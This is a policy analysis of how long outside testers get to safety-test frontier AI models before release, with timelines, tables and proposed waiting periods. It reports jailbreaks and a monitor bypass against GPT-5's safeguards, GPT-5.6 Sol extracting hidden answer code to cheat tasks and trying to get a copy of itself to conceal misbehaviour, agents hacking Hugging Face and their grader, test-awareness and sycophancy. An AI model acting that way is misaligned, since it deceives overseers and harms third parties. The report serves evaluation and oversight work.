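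Nineteen biology PhDs had ten days to find ways around GPT-5's biological safeguards. They worked about 380 hours in total and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of these gave information of practical use for a weapon, and that its filter would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the safeguards for 80 hours over one week. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring system, though using it made the model's answers much worse.

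CAISI and UK AISI also had early access to GPT-5, but OpenAI did not say for how long. CAISI worked under a new agreement with the company. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of the safeguards, along with information that no ordinary attacker would have, including the monitor's design and reasoning. The institute found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's own refusals, and one of them got past every layer of protection.

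When OpenAI published the system card on launch day, it was still fixing that last jailbreak and planned to deal with some of FAR.AI's findings after the launch. OpenAI argued that anyone using the jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account, which is plausible for a determined user who needs weeks of help. But even though METR had four weeks for this launch, the people testing the safeguards still found problems too late for OpenAI to fix them before release.

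OpenAI saved some time by reusing earlier work. GPT-5 had the same biological filters as ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released shortly before, and the company did not retest them for GPT-5. Relying on the earlier tests is reasonable as long as the new model's answers resemble the old one's. Such reuse can also shorten a launch schedule without anyone deciding to drop a test.

### Ten days to a draft report

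METR's next evaluation for OpenAI covered the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and took two weeks, one week less than the GPT-5 evaluation. METR published a dated log of it.

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR gets access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI its checklist |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
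| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions on the checklist |
| 11 November | METR learns that the checkpoint from 7 November is the final one |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected its results with that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 November | METR publishes the report |

Except for results that METR labelled as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the warning on 12 November. The main results therefore rest on at most a week of testing, and METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report after only two days. A count of days would also include time that METR lost because, according to the log, it didn't know during the first week which version was final and had to repeat much of its work.

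METR could work this quickly because it asked a narrower question. It had already concluded that a modest improvement on GPT-5 would be safe in the areas it studied, so it only had to check whether Codex-Max was such an improvement. The estimated time horizon rose to about two hours and 40 minutes, and METR judged the model a low-risk step. It also extrapolated the trend and concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to become dangerous in these ways within six months, barring a sudden breakthrough. If an evaluation can cover the next six months, the tests for each launch in that period can be shorter.

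The shorter evaluation was also less thorough in some areas. METR read reasoning from 81 runs, some by an early checkpoint, and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It tried OpenAI's own agent program but didn't have a complete like-for-like comparison with its usual one. It also didn't assess the risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work, as it had for GPT-5. METR had found that assessing this risk convincingly might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

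### UK AISI and three Claude models

UK AISI tested three of Anthropic's models within five months, which allows a comparison of launches with the same tester and developer. The figures come from miclchen's AI-assisted list, which quotes Anthropic's system cards, and deserve more caution than METR's own dates.

UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. Apollo Research also tested the model, and both testers had less than a week, according to a paper by Stein and colleagues that miclchen cites. Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked for the testing at "fairly short notice" and that the testers had worked with a "very rapid turnaround".

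UK AISI had slightly longer with Claude Opus 4.5. It tested the model for eight days from 13 November, finishing three or four days before the launch on 24 November. CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red teaming. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, CAISI again had one week but UK AISI had only three working days.

UK AISI had at most five working days to test Sonnet 4.5, about six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Unless the institute had become much faster since 2024, three days were enough only for its quickest automated tests. It may have chosen to do less because it had examined the previous model ten weeks earlier, but the published figures don't include a reason for the drop.

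Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January, and a second the following Monday. It therefore had access for 12 days before the launch, with at most eight full working days after the second checkpoint arrived. Apollo indicated that it tested for less time than these dates suggest. It decided that reaching a conclusion would require further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It declined to give a formal assessment "at this stage", and Anthropic released the model without one.

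This is stronger evidence of a time shortage than a tester's general complaint, because Apollo had access to the model and still couldn't give an opinion. Its tests may also have become harder to interpret. Apollo had found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of an evaluation, so the model might have behaved well only to pass. Inventing new tests is harder to schedule than running a standard set, which takes a predictable number of days.

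### Launches with no known duration

There is no known figure for how long Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, all released between May and December 2025, were safety-tested. None of the four is on miclchen's list, though the list may be incomplete.

METR reported in the summer of 2025 that it had evaluated Claude 4 and Grok 4, but it gave no dates or conditions of access. METR's list of evaluation reports has no separate entry for either model. METR may have tested both only after their release.

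Almost all the known durations from this period are for OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it is unclear from the public record whether Google DeepMind and xAI gave outside testers more or less time.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to a passage from the system card that miclchen quotes. That was eight days of active testing within an access window of about three weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio finished. In those two weeks, OpenAI had time to act on the results, but also to change the model. Nearly 200 early-access partners also tried GPT-5.5 on their own work before the release and gave feedback. Such feedback is useful to a developer but does not replace testing by a specialist in biological weapons.

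The length of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has not been published. OpenAI gave METR good access, providing the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to METR's questions about the company. But METR could not get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

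The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and would not enable fully automated AI research.

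Another week with the same tasks would probably not have helped much. METR needed harder tasks that a model couldn't cheat on, and those take months to build, so ideally the work would be done before the model arrives. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them. But if later models seemed better behaved, METR would want to know whether they had merely learned to avoid detection, and it thought no ordinary pre-release evaluation could establish that.

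METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. That is about the same as its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and half of the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

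METR called the evaluation preliminary. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was complying with the thresholds in its policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as another outside evaluator.

The table collects the published times since the summer of 2025.

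| Launch | Outside tester | Time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks, with three weeks of testing | Access window and active testing time |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | FAR.AI | One week | Active testing time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Seven days | Access window |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Active testing time, including the report |
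| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days | Active testing time |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Length of access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | Probably active testing time |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Length of access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Access window, with less time for testing |
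| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | Active testing time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Length of access |

### "Days instead of weeks"

In July 2026, some testers complained that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, and the developer capped the number of requests, so they soon reached the limit and couldn't run large tests before the launch.

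Axios did not identify these testers or say which models they meant, so nobody can check the complaint against particular dates. It fits the record for Claude Opus 4.6 well. It fits METR's record less well, because METR got ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 two months after the article. The testers may also have been comparing 2026 with different years. Compared with METR's access to GPT-5, the reduction was real, but METR did not get much more than two weeks with o1-preview in 2024.

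The shared connection is a separate problem that none of the four measures of a testing window would capture. If three organisations share a connection for a week and each gets a third of the capacity, each has the equivalent of a little over two days of full use, but the record would still show a week for each. Limits on use predate 2026, since Apollo had worked under a cap when it read GPT-5's reasoning a year earlier.

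Each test also required more computing power and money, because models had become too capable for the old tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious, undisclosed software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Evaluators who have many tests ready can make good use of a short testing window, but few could afford to stockpile tests this expensive.

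Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows were short and access was limited because developers give access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that insists on another week risks getting no access to the next model. Chan's explanation would apply under any government that leaves testing voluntary, including the one that set up the US institute.

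### Evaluators inside the company

While testers were complaining about short windows, developers gave some outsiders much deeper access, and some of that access was no longer tied to a launch. METR began to assess companies as well as individual models, first in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. It recommends that these reviews cover a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A tester who receives a finished model shortly before launch can learn little about any of these.

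An incident in July made the case for this approach more urgent. During OpenAI's safety testing, its models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. A longer wait before public release would not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during the tests.

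Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument. Apollo wrote that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also thought that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors all internal use of it. Apollo had an interest in the matter, since it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but METR had made much the same point about timing after testing GPT-5.

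Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This was part of a wider plan to slow the growth of AI abilities so that companies had time to make their models safe and outsiders had time to confirm it.

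On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic provides the six-member team with workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access.

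Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the waste in a short testing window. They can prepare tests before a model is finished, and they don't spend the first days learning how to connect to it. They can also ask staff directly about a strange result. But tests of the finished safeguards would still have to wait until the last days before a launch, and UK AISI found serious holes in the safeguards of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

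Outsiders also have to take more on trust when the evidence is confidential. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, though they know where evidence is missing.

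METR's terms of access differed considerably between two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report done within a few weeks of each other. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the embedded access. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

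METR also had extensive non-public data from Anthropic for the other review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published this disagreement on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July and three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team.

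## How much time is enough: what longer tests find and what rules now ask

UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR had four weeks with GPT-5. Whether either was enough depends on how long a competent test takes. Evaluators have written extensively about this, and since July 2025 regulators, company leaders and researchers have proposed testing times ranging from 10 to 90 days.

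### What testers do with extra days

Charnock and colleagues give the most direct answer, writing in January 2026 that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts, do some red teaming and run public benchmarks, which gives them a rough idea of what a model can do. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build an agent program to suit the model or repeat tests that failed. This is an informed judgement based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave some testers more time than others. The evaluations of 2024 to 2026 mostly support it.

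Evaluators need new tests when a model is too capable for the old ones or behaves unexpectedly. Apollo Research would have needed new tests before it could give an opinion on Claude Opus 4.6.

Better elicitation can change a result within days, as METR found when it adapted its agent program to o1-preview. Testers can also inflate a score if they tune their set-up on tasks they later use for scoring. UK AISI therefore keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring, which means it needs more tasks.

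Repeated runs reduce the role of luck. If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%.

Repeating a test matters most when a model appears unable to do something. In OpenAI's test on the imitation retailer's network, o3 failed all 30 of its unaided attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 30 times in a row about a fifth of the time. Thirty failures can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%, and it would take about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. A real attacker might be willing to try 300 times. Testers can run many attempts at once, so more attempts need not take more days unless the developer limits the number of requests.

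Fixing faults in a test set-up takes an unpredictable amount of time. The American and British institutes had to correct faults in their set-up for o1 and run the full set of tests again. Such faults usually make a model look weaker than it is, so an evaluator who runs out of time will tend to understate the danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time can also prevent false alarms, because testers can check a worrying result before they report it.

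UK AISI tests models in stages, running the slower tests only if the quicker ones give a worrying or surprising result. A few days of automated tests can lead to one to two weeks of standard tests, and then to several weeks of full red teaming and trials with human participants. If "several" means three or four, a model that triggers every stage needs between four and a half and six and a half weeks of testing. An evaluator with seven days could find a reason for concern on the third day and not have time to investigate it properly.

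UK AISI also did not know how often its quick tests would miss dangers that the slower ones would have found. If a quick test missed one, the investigation would stop at the first stage and the report would be reassuring.

### What longer tests cost

Charnock and colleagues name three drawbacks of longer tests. The developer's staff have to spend more time overseeing the evaluators, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much during the test that the results no longer describe the version the public gets.

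A delay can set a developer back considerably. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If four weeks of outside testing added four weeks to the schedule, that delay would be two thirds as long as a six-week one. Testing can add less time than that, because outsiders can start on a checkpoint while the developer is still tuning the model.

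But a longer access window usually begins with an older version of the model, so longer testing can mean testing a model that is less like the released one. UK AISI considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one closely enough for the results to carry over, but it called how to define that resemblance an open scientific problem. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint, then repeat the automated tests on the final version to see whether the results have changed. Anthropic did something similar with its human trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

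### Why the time needed may grow

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In 2026, the institute's experts needed a similar time, six hours, for GPT-5.5.

Even a seven-hour attack fits into one long working day, so the attack alone hardly justifies a month of access. Testing takes longer because the developer then has to fix the vulnerability and the experts have to attack the new version, which may take them longer than the old one did. If they succeed again, the cycle repeats. With GPT-5.5, UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration after a single round.

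Tests of autonomous work are becoming slower and more expensive for a different reason. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person, which is usually measured by paying people to do it. If three people attempt each task at $100 an hour, the rate most of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the Financial Times had earned, a ten-minute task costs $50 to calibrate and a 40-hour task costs $12,000. Evaluators can do this before a model arrives, but they can't run the model on the task until they have it. If a software fault ruins a run after a day, they lose that day of testing.

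In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal for testing models before their developers use them internally, annawang (2026) argues that more capable models have faults that are harder to bring out in short periods. Examples include faults that arise in swarms of agents working together, on long tasks, and in models that remember earlier work. A model that behaves well for an hour may not do so after a week of accumulating notes and instructions, and a three-day test is too short to show this. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, though the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that swarms can behave in ways their developer did not expect.

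Testing takes more work when models can recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues note that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. A low rate of deception is therefore no longer enough, and testers also have to find out why the rate is low, by reading the model's reasoning or by building situations that look less like tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could help by sharing full records of their own tests, which would give outsiders more examples to compare.

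Not every launch needs a longer test than the one before. METR needed less time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for GPT-5 because it only had to check whether the new model was a modest improvement. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues think that testers may only need to send prompts and read the answers for a minor update, but may need full access to the internal workings of a model with much greater ability. The same reasoning applies to time, but only if somebody can tell in advance that an update is minor.

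### What more days can't fix

OpenAI responded to complaints about short testing by saying that automation had made testing more efficient. UK AISI agrees that automated tests are efficient and can cover a large share of the abilities that cause concern. Human red teamers cover fewer areas and usually try each scenario only once. But automated tests do not resemble the way people use a model, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. It uses them mainly to decide where its experts should look.

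Preparation probably saves more time than automation. UK AISI designs its experiments, has them reviewed and approves them before it connects to a new model. Its staff also draft the report in advance, including the form of the results and main claims, and leave only the final prompts and settings until the model arrives. No institute can prepare for a surprise this way, but planning ahead also makes it harder for testers to choose the most striking result afterwards.

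More time is also a poor substitute for better access, as ARC's test of GPT-4 showed. Each further day of prompting is likely to reveal less than the day before. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could alter a model's internal workings found dangerous abilities that they had not found through prompting.

Testers miss some failures because they aren't looking for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve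 launches specifically measured sycophancy, and it decided to go ahead based on the users' reaction.

Running the same tests for another month would have produced the same good scores, which makes this failure the best example of one that a longer testing window would not have prevented by itself. The example is imperfect, though, because the expert testers had noticed something, and with more time OpenAI could have turned their unease into a proper test. It would also have had to give their opinion more weight than the users' approval.

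### Testing before there is a launch date

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that models should be tested during training because they can do harm before release. METR raised the same concern after it tested GPT-5. On this view, even a long test in the month before launch comes too late, and the number of days between a tester's first access and the public release is the wrong measure.

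UK AISI had described a version of this approach by early 2025. It suggested testing a model during training once its scores passed those of the best existing models, and again after release if the developer added tools or outsiders found new ways to improve its performance. A major upgrade to an agent program can change what a model is able to do, even when the model itself stays the same.

Testing during training would spread the work over months and give developers time to act on the results. It would not replace tests of the finished model and its safeguards. After release, millions of people will also try things that a company's own staff never would. The better conclusion from Hobbhahn's argument is that developers need to test at both stages, which makes the total testing time longer.

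### The EU's 20 business days

The best-known minimum comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a guide to the duties that the EU AI Act places on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The Code covers what the Act calls systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.

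Companies that sign the Code promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The drafters wrote that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days.

The sentence begins with "For example", so the 20 days are an illustration. The signatories promise an appropriate amount of time, which depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A company could defend ten days for a familiar automated test, and an evaluator could argue that a new kind of test needs 40. Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20 days a requirement, which goes further than the text. A company that gave its evaluators two weeks would have to explain why that was appropriate, but it would not automatically have broken the Code.

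The 20-day period applies to the developer's own evaluation teams as well as to outsiders. The provision doesn't tie it to the final version of a model. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they don't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. Twenty days with a suitable checkpoint could therefore count.

The drafters also addressed problems other than the number of days. Evaluation teams are to get enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, engineers to help find faults, and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Twenty days under these conditions would be much more useful than 20 days on a shared connection with a cap on requests.

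Under one exception, a company may skip outside testing if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must bring no materially different risks, and its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the older model's. The company must also know of no difference that would make the new model more dangerous. A cheaper or smaller version of an existing model might meet these conditions, but a new frontier model normally wouldn't, because developers release such models when they score higher.

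The other exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more because there are so few specialist evaluators. If several companies launch models in the same month, some may truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available.

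The Code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting wrote in the opening statement of *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. The AI Act behind it is binding, however, and a company that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code is obeying the Act.

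The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was to gain the power to enforce them a year later, when it could demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. Until then, a company that gave its testers a week risked little more than criticism.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had far less than 20 days of access. For example, they had one week each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and its figure fills one of the gaps in that year's record.

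The Code also has rules for testing after release. Unless the new model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules let evaluators finish work that a short access window interrupted, but they can't prevent harm in the first weeks after a launch.

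### The American order and the AEF-1 standard

The United States has no comparable minimum. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice.

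The American figure of "up to 30 days" is a maximum. It limits how early the government can expect to see a model, and a company that gave access three days before a launch would still be within it. The European figure describes how long competent testing takes, so the two are not directly comparable. Thirty calendar days contain 21 or 22 business days in most months, slightly more than the European figure. After getting access, government staff would also need time to connect to the model and adapt their tests, and the developer would need time to respond to the results.

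AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets what Charnock and colleagues describe as minimum operating conditions, including that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues cite the standard on access, but the only minimum they mention for time is the EU's. They expect companies and evaluators who follow a shared standard to spend less time negotiating the terms of each test, so AEF-1 could still save days indirectly.

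### Waiting periods inside the company

The longest periods in the debate apply to using a model to improve later ones, rather than to its public release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the period substantially.

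Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. This rule would not stop developers from releasing a model to the public on the first day of the waiting period. Separate parts of his plan cover testing. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out mandatory tests.

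Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It applies after the company trains any model that advances the frontier, and it bars only research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. They could spend the two weeks testing it, but the rule doesn't require them to.

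Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. A company that waits alone also gives its competitors an advantage, which an industry-wide law would prevent.

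Forecasters have estimated how much the waiting periods would slow AI development. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days to delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to the rule throughout. Both figures are the middle values of wide ranges (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Neither set covers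 how many dangers a developer would discover while it waited.

The proposal by annawang comes closer to a minimum testing time. A developer would have to file a new checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait at least 10 calendar days before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. Lawmakers might gradually raise the waiting period to 90 days. The hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents, would let the auditor confirm that the version in use was the one that had completed the waiting period. That would settle the argument about whether a tested checkpoint was "near final". Developers could keep training the model during the wait, but each new version they wanted to use would need its own waiting period.

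AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would add a condition to Amodei's plan. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposed that no model should help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would help developers improve alignment step by step. The sycophantic update gives his view some support, because OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to the public. But the rule would also give companies a new reason to hurry, since each day of testing before launch would delay their use of the model for research. Without a separate minimum for safety tests, the access window might shrink further.

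Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and Constantin reported that some launches had slipped as a result. Because the pause depends on a condition rather than a date, it avoids the main weakness of a fixed period, which a company can wait out without fixing anything. But the condition is harder to verify than a 28-day wait, because Anthropic decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough.

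The table converts the periods to calendar days.

| Rule or proposal | Stated length | Calendar days | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least 20 business days, as an example | About 28 | Time for evaluation teams to prepare, run and analyse tests |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | At most 30 | Voluntary government access before release |
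| annawang's proposal, November 2026 | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | 10 to 90 | Safety testing before other internal use |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | 60 to 90 | Wait before a model helps to improve later ones |
| Anthropic's own rule, November 2026 | 14 days | 14 | Wait before a model helps to improve later ones |
| Patel's proposal, December 2026 | At least 90 days | At least 90 | Public use before a model helps to build its successor |

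Only the European and American periods can be compared directly with the access windows that outside evaluators have had. The European one is better for this comparison because it is a minimum. The drafters included preparation and analysis in the 20 days, so it should be compared with the whole time testers had a model before its release, not just the days they ran tests. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, coincidentally the date of the Code's final version, and its four weeks of access contained exactly 20 business days.

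## Break in 2025 or earlier decline: comparing the figures

A fair test of whether testing time changed in 2025 needs figures for the same kind of tester and the same measure, from both before and after January 2025. Comparing GPT-4's six months with the "days" of April 2025 suggests that testing time collapsed. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, which suggests that testing time more than tripled. Both pairs of figures are real, but the first mixes two measures.

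### The testing times side by side

METR also had about a week with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint before that model's release, and it has confirmed that it got access to GPT-5 four weeks before launch. UK AISI started on GPT-5's safeguards much earlier. It began red teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and met the company's staff roughly every week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025). GPT-5 came out 68 to 98 days later, although part of the work was on ChatGPT agent.

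SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 only for its eight days of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a start date of 3 June for four private red-teaming organisations. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI released Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June. OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July. The red teams had 23 days before the limited release and 36 before the general release.

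| Model and release date | Tester | Measure | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Outside experts | Whole testing programme, including retraining | About 180 | Murgia |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | Active testing time | 7 | The Washington Post |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | Access window | About 70 | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | Active testing time | Up to 6 with the later version, 14 with any version | OpenAI |
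| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Outside red teamers | Access window | 35 to 42 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | Access window | 7 | METR |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | Active testing time | 15 to 21 | OpenAI and miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Active testing time | 21, in an access window of 28 | miclchen and METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | UK AISI | Access window for safeguards, shared with ChatGPT agent | 68 to 98 | *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* |
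| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access window | 7 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Active testing time | 10 to 14 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Active testing time | 8 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Probably active testing time | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | Length of access | 8 | SecureBio |
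| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | Access window | 36 | OpenAI |
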